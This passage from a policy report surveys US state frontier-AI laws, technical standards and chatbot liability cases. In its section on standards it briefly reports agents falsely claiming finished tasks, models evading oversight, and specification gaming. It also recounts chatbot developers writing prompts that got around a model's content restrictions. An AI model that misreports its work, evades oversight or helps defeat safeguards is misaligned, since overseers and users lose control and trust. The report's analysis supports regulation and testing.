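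If A distilled its model into a smaller one, the small model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations, but the 2025 bill's distillation test would still have covered it if the compute cost more than $5 million. B could have made a "frontier model" in the same way, although it would not have been a "large developer" without spending over $100 million in total. The amended law has no such test. Neither New York's nor California's compute count refers to distillation, so it is unclear whether the compute used for the large model counts towards the small model's total.

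New York also dropped some requirements about evidence. The 2025 bill required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The tests had to examine whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it or combining it with other software. This would have helped with products like B's, because A would have had to consider how fine-tuning could affect its model's safety training. The amended law requires a published framework and summaries of assessments, which give outsiders much less to check.

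The amendment also removed a type of reportable incident based on the model's own conduct. The original list included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's four kinds of incident instead. These are clearer, but they would not cover an agent that took dangerous actions on its own without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone.

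The amended Act goes beyond California's in a few respects. A's framework must describe "in detail" how A handles each subject. The 72-hour period for reporting an incident can start when A learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so A cannot delay the report by postponing a formal finding. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules, including ones that add reporting requirements.

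Large frontier developers also have to file a disclosure statement with that office, naming their owners and contact persons, and renew it at least every two years. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. These developers pay proportional shares of the office's costs, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York. If B sells its assistant to employers there, A's model operates in the state, which may bring A under the Act even if A has no office in New York.

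None of this applies yet. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53.

### Illinois and federal pre-emption

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

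Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to technical experts in frontier safety, and can read unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. If A commits in its framework to testing for power-seeking, the auditor can check that A ran the tests, but the auditor has no obvious reason to object if A made no such commitment.

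Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI had opposed similar laws but endorsed this one, calling it a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set the national standard. Engine, which represents startups, argues that rules for the most resource-heavy models also affect the startups that build on them. That seems plausible for B, which has no duties under these laws but depends on A's decisions about what to release and on what terms.

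California may soon go further. In September 2026, amid alarm about incidents with rogue AI, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 mandates few safety standards, so mandatory standards would be a substantial change.

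On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law that pre-empts them. SB 53 includes a clause under which it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

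In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For those three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

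Under this wording, whether a state law survives would depend on whether it regulates models or systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act clearly concern the development of models. A law on hiring software or companion chatbots regulates a product, so a state could argue that it still applies. B would be a difficult case because it fine-tunes a model to build a product, and a state rule about its training data could arguably count as regulating either the model or the product.

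In mid-September, Congress was still considering the issue, and members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The state laws remain valid unless Congress or the courts intervene.

### Whether B becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning

If B fine-tunes A's model with 10^22 FLOP, the EU's one-third rule makes it fairly clear that B does not become a model provider. Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. SB 53 has no such rule, so B's status depends on how one reads its definitions.

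B's fine-tuned version is probably a frontier model. The compute count includes "the original training run", with no stated requirement that the same company carried it out. On that reading, B's version took about 3.0001×10^26 FLOP. B could object that its version is no longer a foundation model, since B designed it to rank job applications and not for general output. That argument might succeed for B's finished product, but the fine-tuned network can probably still do most of what A's original can.

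However, B is probably not a frontier *developer*. The definition requires that the company itself "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and B used only one ten-thousandth of that. The definition could be read to include A's original run, because it refers back to the compute count for frontier models, but then everyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the requirement, making it redundant. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

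The two readings give different results for some other companies as well:

| Training | Company's own compute (FLOP) | Total compute | Frontier developer if only its own compute counts? | If earlier compute also counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fine-tunes A's model | 10^22 | 3.0001×10^26 | No | Yes |
| A company trains a model with 8×10^25 and adds 4×10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
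| A company adds 3×10^25 to someone else's model of 9×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 | No | Yes |
| A company adds 1.5×10^26 to A's model | 1.5×10^26 | 4.5×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows a weakness of the narrow reading. The finished model is over the threshold, but neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report or disclose an incident. The EU guidelines have a similar gap when two companies share the training.

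The broad reading has worse consequences. Suppose B were a software company with $2 billion in revenue. Using a tiny amount of compute on job applications would make it a large frontier developer, and it would have to publish a framework for managing the risk of biological weapons. If B were small, it would only have to publish basic facts about its model, report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements and protect whistleblowers. It would face no civil penalty for failing to publish or report.

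New York uses the same definition as California. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This leaves out the phrase about what the person has used, so the broad reading is somewhat easier to defend under the Illinois bill. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the laws cover them. The check should be short for a company of B's size, but an explicit rule from the states would be better.

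On the narrow reading, A publishes a transparency report on the model it released, and B owes no report for its own version. If B's fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, A's published assessment may no longer describe the model C's staff are using. A's assessment should arguably cover this possibility, because SB 53 counts making a model available "for modification" as deployment.

### Two laws on deployed products

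California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, applies regardless of how much compute went into the model. As enacted in October 2025, it covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. The duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users, even if another company trained the model. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and it must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. People who suffer injury from a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and can still bring the kinds of lawsuits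 that families have already filed over chatbots. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties. SB 243's self-harm rule is an alignment duty on a system, and a filter could be enough to meet it, as with the EU's ban on intimate images. B's assistant is not a companion, so SB 243 would not normally apply to it.

Colorado's AI Act applies much more directly to B's product. As enacted in 2024, it required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about matters such as employment. B and C would both have had duties, regardless of the size of A's training run. Lawmakers later postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and considered rewriting the Act before then. In April, Cooley (2026) described the proposed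 amendments as a move from a broad category of "high-risk AI" to a narrower approach focused on decisions, and it was unclear whether they would pass in time. Under both approaches, the hiring decision triggers the law. If B's assistant ranks older applicants lower, evidence about A's model would help find the cause, but the law mainly addresses how the finished assistant affects applicants.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

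SB 53 uses a model's training compute to identify the companies it regulates. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose identifying the companies directly, for example by how much they spend on AI research and development. The duties would apply to each company's activities as a whole.

Training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss a capable model and cover a mediocre one. A company's research budget is also a rough measure, but it does not depend on one method of building AI.

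Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many of the risks come from how a company operates. A thief could steal research secrets as well as weights. A model could cause harm during training or internal use, before a law that regulates releases would apply. A company could also ignore its own safety staff. Rules about security, internal use and whistleblowers address such problems for all of a company's models. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks instead of approving every loan.

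Entity-based rules would also spare most startups and universities. The most serious objection is that a small company exempted this way could build something dangerous. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and might need additional legislation. Entity-based rules would be slow to cover a company that achieved a great deal with little money, or one that modified a powerful model whose weights were public.

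Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of a laboratory that has no product yet. Research spending suits such a laboratory better, but outsiders may find it hard to verify, and companies could dispute which expenses count as AI research. Companies might also split their activities among subsidiaries to stay below a revenue threshold, and SB 53 counts affiliates' revenues together to discourage this.

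Regulating the company also does not remove the need for evidence about models and systems. An auditor might find that A has a competent safety team, follows its procedures and protects its weights, but someone would still have to test A's latest model to find out whether it tends to deceive people.

SB 53 already regulates the company to a considerable extent. Its framework covers all of A's frontier models, A's internal governance, and A's use of models before release. The whistleblower rules go furthest because, once a company is a frontier developer, they protect reports about risks from any of its foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. New York adds registration and ownership disclosure, and Illinois adds audits of the company's compliance.

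But the trigger is still a model. A company that spent $10 billion a year on research and trained only models below the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53. The transparency and incident reports also concern particular models. Combining the two kinds of rules seems reasonable because company-wide rules can cover security and internal use, while reports on individual models provide evidence of how each one behaves.

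By 1 January 2027, and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine when the law applies. It must consider how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department could recommend a different compute threshold or a test based more on the company, but the legislature would have to adopt any change.

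## Technical standards: certifying an organisation, a system or a model

Most AI laws leave practical details open. The EU AI Act will require Firm B to test its hiring assistant for accuracy and bias, but it does not specify which tests to use or how many errors are too many. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or gives advice, usually after experts from companies, governments and universities have negotiated the text. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but a law can reward companies that do.

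### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

In the EU, the Commission starts the process by requesting standards on particular legal requirements. For the AI Act, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. EU officials attend its meetings but do not draft. National members comment on each draft in a stage called the enquiry. Once a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

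That reference gives a harmonised standard its legal effect, the "presumption of conformity". As the European Commission explains, authorities then have to disprove compliance. If B followed a harmonised standard on risk management, an authority that thought B had overlooked a risk would have to show that B had breached the law. If B used its own method instead, B would have to show that the method was good enough.

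The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. An annex to each standard lists them. B could comply fully with a standard on logging and still have to prove that it had tested for bias.

State laws in the United States have given standards some legal force. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed a recognised framework. It named the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but it does not require them to adopt any particular one.

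### A laboratory with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to organisations. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its AI could affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct problems. It can then hire an independent body to certify that it meets the requirements. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

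Suppose A holds one too, with the scope "the development and provision of general-purpose AI models". The scope mentions models, but the auditor has certified how A manages its work on them. ISO/IEC 42001 requires A to define how it tests its AI and against what criteria, but A chooses the criteria. If A's procedures require a deception test before every release, the auditor can pick a few releases and check that A ran the test and a responsible manager reviewed the result.

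The auditor mainly checks whether company A handled the test result as its procedures require, so A could hold the same certificate whether its model deceived testers in 1% of trials or in 40%. Strict release criteria would stop the 40% model, but a company with lax criteria could release it and still comply with them.

The certificate also isn't tied to any version of the model. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year, and A will probably release several models in that time. The certificate's scope may leave out parts of the company, such as a research team that uses unreleased models. It also doesn't cover B, which changes the model after A has finished with it.

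Even so, Employer C can reasonably infer from the certificate that A keeps records of its tests and has made someone responsible for acting on them. B could ask A for those records, which would be more useful than the certificate.

In the EU, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues, more fundamentally, that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people outside it. This contrast is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals and society, though it lets the organisation decide how much weight to give them.

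JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard published in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It too applies to the organisation, specifically to providers of AI systems. B can already follow a harmonised standard for its quality management, but apparently not yet one for the assistant's performance.

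The legal benefit of EN 18286 is slightly uncertain. The European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. Still, the Commission requested and cited the standard, so it evidently expects companies to be able to rely on it. If B is a small or medium-sized firm, it may not need the whole standard, because the European Union decided in the Digital Omnibus to let all such firms meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, as only microenterprises could before.

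### Internal controls under the White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, also focuses on organisations. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

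An internal control is a procedure that helps ensure that a company's staff follow its policies, such as a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. The standards for these controls will apply to each company, whatever the size of its models. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may start without shared criteria. The standards have not been published, so it is not yet clear whether they will require auditors to examine a model's behaviour. If they resemble financial controls, an auditor would check that a company has a process for stopping a release, but would not test the model it released.

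### Standards for systems

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, guides an organisation through identifying which people an AI system might affect and how. For the hiring assistant, B would consider applicants as well as C's recruiters, and might note that older applicants could lose out. The standard contains guidance rather than binding requirements, so B cannot get a certificate for it. If B says it has followed the standard, it is claiming to have considered possible harms and written them down. B may have predicted that the assistant could mark down older applicants, but may not have measured whether it does.

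NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is broader. It organises the work on an AI system into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends, under "measure", that organisations evaluate a system's safety, reliability and fairness and document the results. NIST does not certify anyone, so a company that claims to follow the framework is relying on its own assessment. The framework also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. B could measure a gap between age groups, document it and accept it, though discrimination law might prohibit this.

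The European standards for high-risk systems should be stricter, because they have to turn the Act's requirements into something a provider can check. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The table shows the latest publicly documented stage of the main standards.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
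| EN 18286 | Quality management | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 7 May 2026, publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026, publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft, January 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft, January 2026 |
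| prEN 18284 | Data quality | Working draft, January 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the stage of the risk management draft. The programme is late. The logging draft was due to go to enquiry in February 2025 but went 15 months later (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*), and the cybersecurity draft was more than eight months late (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*). The Luxembourg government website Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in preparation.

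The rules for hiring systems start on 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard is published on schedule and the Commission reviews it equally fast, B will have roughly three months to use it before the rules apply. Any further delay could mean B has to prove by its own methods that it meets the logging requirement.

National members of CEN and CENELEC normally hold a formal vote on a standard after the enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies will save time by skipping this vote for the affected drafts if the enquiry goes well, and JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A weakness that a commenter spots could therefore remain in the first published version. The Commission could still refuse to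 cite that version, but this would cause another delay.

Few outsiders can follow the drafting because the working drafts are confidential until the enquiry, although they will largely determine what companies have to do. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her investigation also covered how inclusive the process is and how the Commission reviews its results, as the European Commission's reply shows.

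*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises standards work on robustness for treating all neural networks alike, whatever their architecture or use, and for leaving generative and general-purpose models largely uncovered. This could be a problem for B. A conventional classifier might fail because someone altered a few numbers in its input, but a language model might rank a candidate differently because the candidate wrote "led a team" instead of "managed a team". A robustness standard that did not cover rephrasing would miss this.

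### Standards for models

Models have far fewer standards of their own. This partly reflects the shortage of definitions of "AI model" that Sun and colleagues found.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* applies to A more directly than NIST's general framework does. The guidance, whose second draft appeared in January 2025, advises developers on how to anticipate, measure and reduce the risk that people deliberately use a model to cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer that follows it will test what its model can do for an attacker and how well its safeguards work. The guidance isn't designed to detect a model that deceives its users on its own initiative. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI covers more kinds of risk, including false statements and harmful bias, but like the misuse guidance it is voluntary, and it applies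 to both models and systems.

There is no harmonised European standard for general-purpose models. The AI Act anticipates one (European Union, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards all concern AI systems or their providers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to test the code of practice first, which could leave companies without a standard until at least 2030. The Commission does not appear to have requested one since.

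A can rely on the code of practice in the meantime, but only a harmonised standard would give it the presumption of conformity. The delay has some advantages, since a standard from 2024 might have required tests that today's models pass easily or can detect as tests. But the delay also means that B, whose product is far less capable of causing a catastrophe, will probably have detailed standards years before A does.

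An American framework may be ready sooner. ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, published *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026) to invite participants to help write INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI. It gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples. ANSI describes what the framework covers as "general-purpose AI systems", although the risks it describes come largely from the underlying models.

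Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026). It would cover benchmarking and red-teaming, and aim to make results reproducible and comparable. This could help A and B compare their tests, but a shared method does not by itself set a passing score or require anyone to run a test.

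### Agents with parts from different makers

AI agents make it harder to decide what a standard should assess. Suppose B's assistant combines A's model with B's memory and another firm's scheduling agent, which offers interview times to applicants. The combination could still go wrong even if each company assessed its own part properly.

Standards bodies have mostly tried to fit agents into existing categories. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the draft European standards do not use "agent" as a category, and that an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, should address how to define it. The paper also finds that ISO/IEC 42005 has no method for chains of agents, so B's impact assessment might cover the applicants the assistant ranks but miss those the scheduling agent excludes, such as people who can't attend during working hours. The draft international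 guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, assumes that a person reviews separate outputs from a single system.

Cybersecurity standards address the problem more directly. The paper argues that Article 15 of the AI Act requires limits on what an agent can do, and that these limits must be outside the model. The model may not follow a system prompt that forbids the assistant to delete applications. If the software never gives the model a delete function, however, the assistant cannot delete them. B can verify this system-level safeguard without knowing much about A's model.

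Such limits work less well when the agent needs the access it might misuse. The assistant has to send messages to C's staff, so no permission setting can stop it from sending false ones. The paper cites red-teaming of deployed agents in which some agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. A log of the assistant's messages would only contain the false report, so B also needs a log of which files the assistant opened.

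The paper describes two ways training could lead a model to evade oversight. The training text contains many examples of people and organisations doing so, and reinforcement learning may have rewarded evasion, even unintentionally. Either could affect the assistant despite clear instructions from B. A European standard on human oversight would be an obvious place to require a test for this. The January 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 covered human oversight, transparency and logging, but by June its published scope included only logging.

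In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its request for information covered the security of agents, including malicious instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads. It also covered "specification gaming", in which an AI satisfies the letter of its goal but not the intent, as the assistant does when it skips long applications to work faster. The request was a call for ideas, so it imposes no duty to test for specification gaming.

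### Whether any standard requires a test of propensities

| Standard | Object | Test of a propensity? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 | Organisation | Only if the company's own procedures, or another law, call for one |
| White House control standards | Company | Unknown until publication |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | System | No, it guides an assessment of possible effects |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | System | Recommends measuring bias and safety |
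| European drafts on bias, accuracy and robustness | High-risk system | Probably, for bias and errors |
| NIST's misuse guidance | Model | Mainly covers capabilities and safeguards |

None of the standards in force seems to require a test for deception, power-seeking or evasion of oversight. The European draft on bias comes closest to requiring a propensity test, but whether it does require one will depend on its final wording. Because Article 10 of the Act is about datasets, a standard that followed it closely might let B comply by examining its old job applications, without checking how the finished assistant ranks people.

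A standard also needs tests that give similar results when different people run them. This is feasible for age bias, since B and an outside laboratory could both run the same paired applications and compare the rankings. It is much harder for an agent that might deceive its overseers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that validated methods for evaluating agents are almost absent, partly because agents and their tools behave differently from one run to the next. If the assistant lied in one trial out of 200, a second laboratory running the same trials could easily see no lies.

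## Liability for harm: chatbot cases and the EU Product Liability Directive

Firm B may have to pay compensation if its hiring assistant harms the people it talks to, even if no standard requires B to test for such harm. Liability law decides who compensates an injured person. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine Firm A for missing documentation even if nobody has been harmed, whereas a court hearing a compensation claim starts with an injury, then asks what caused it and who could have prevented it. A company can therefore lose such a case despite complying with every regulation, and it may owe the claimant nothing despite breaking several if the breaches did not cause the injury.

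Most claims over AI products rest on negligence or on strict product liability. In negligence, the claimant has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the claimant has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Under either theory, a company has a reason to argue that the fault lay in a part someone else controlled, which in an AI product is often the model.

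### AlienChat and the third-party model

Two developers in China, whom the press calls Wang and Li, created the companion chatbot AlienChat in May 2023. According to Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, they connected it to foreign language models without the required security assessment or registration and wrote system prompts that got around the models' restrictions on obscene content. The app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to HaystackID's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*. Police detained the two developers in April 2024. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing pornographic material for profit.

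This was a criminal case, so the court had to decide guilt, not compensation. But the developers blamed the third-party model, an argument that B might also use in a civil case. The court rejected it. According to Sun and colleagues, the court found the developers at fault because the system's other components had drawn the obscene output from the model.

The court also found that the two developers had not reviewed whether the generated content was safe and legal and had taken no measures to prevent pornographic output, China Daily reported. This ground is broader than the first, which concerned the system prompts they wrote, because it covers a failure to act. A company that wrote a harmless prompt would still be open to this criticism if it did nothing to stop the model from producing such output.

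The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the developers' appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it to wait for expert opinions on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) adds that the judges were considering whether to appoint the experts themselves. The appeal was still undecided in the latest reports, which date from that month, so the first verdict may not stand.

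An expert could test the developers' argument by running the same models with and without the AlienChat prompts. If the models produced obscene text only with the prompts, the first ground would be strong. If they also produced it without them, the prompts would matter less, though the developers would still have sold the output without checking it. But the app ran in 2023 and 2024 on models that other companies controlled, and those versions may no longer be available.

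### Garcia: an app as a product and a model as a component

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with fictional characters, and he became attached to some based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

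On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. At this stage a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether they were.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have ruled out strict product liability. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, but they may treat the thing that delivers them as one. A Florida court had already accepted a claim that a defect in Lyft's app distracted a driver and caused a crash. Judge Anne Conway took the same approach, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent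 content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the conversations may have done the harm, but that they were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

The missing age check concerns only the app. The human mannerisms are harder to assign to either the app or the model, because the app displayed an ellipsis as if the character were typing, while stutters and sounds such as "Uhm" were part of the generated text. The court did not separate the two, and in its order it used the name "Character A.I." sometimes for the language model and sometimes for the app. This matters little when one company controls both, but it leaves little guidance on how to divide responsibility when different companies control the model and the app.

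The distinction between design and expression is also harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft's app. If a company trains a model to flatter people, the flattery is a design choice, but users encounter it only as words. The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred all the claims. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech, so the defendants could have raised the argument again later.

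The claim against Google is closer to A's position. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker of a sound component can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and that integration made the product defective. Google replied that the app contained none of its proprietary parts.

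Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google", where the founders had worked on a language model called LaMDA. The judge held that merely using similar technology that Google had made public would not make Google a substantial participant in Character Technologies' product. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. If true, this could amount to substantial participation. The judge contrasted these allegations with an earlier case, in which a court found that designing car seats together with the car manufacturer was not enough on its own to make the supplier a substantial participant.

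Google strongly disagreed and denied creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025).

The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and ignoring warning signs is not enough. Garcia relied on Google's research into the dangers of its models, including a concern among employees that users would read too much meaning into generated text. A developer's safety research can therefore become evidence against it. Avoiding such research would still be a poor strategy, because under the same ruling a company that releases a product with foreseeable risks it can control has a duty to take precautions, and a jury might well see a decision not to test as careless.

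According to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), the parties settled before any court ruled on the merits. No court therefore decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the model was defective. The case is also a weak precedent for ordinary licensing. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a "complex history" between the two companies, in which the technology originated at Google and partly returned there. In 2024 Google paid for a licence to Character Technologies' model and rehired the founders. If A sells B the same API access it sells everyone, a claimant would have more trouble showing that A participated in the assistant's design. The claimant could still try to prove that A's model was itself defective, which would not depend on A's participation.

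### Suits against a company that makes both

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the product, so it cannot blame a supplier for either. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

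The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm but never ended a conversation. They also allege that OpenAI changed its behaviour guidelines so that the model would keep talking to users who raised the subject instead of refusing. A moderation tool is a system-level safeguard, while training a model to follow new guidelines changes its weights. With a single defendant, a jury could find the product defective without deciding whether the moderation software or the model was at fault.

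*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports OpenAI's answer that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused what happened. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), which describes the question of product or service as unsettled. The Florida ruling does not bind California's courts. In earlier litigation over social media, a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. If OpenAI persuaded the court that ChatGPT is not a product, the Raines could probably still pursue negligence, but they would have to show that OpenAI had been careless.

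The rulings so far have been mostly about procedure. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California brought together twelve suits, including *Raine*, in February. Arnold & Porter noted that month that the court in *Raine* had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

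Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after long use of ChatGPT. A suit in state court concerns her death, and a federal one, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns his. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case because there was "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in it, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing is a separate question from whether it contributed to the suicide. A finding that a model tends to encourage delusions would help both claimants, but each would still have to connect that tendency to a particular death.

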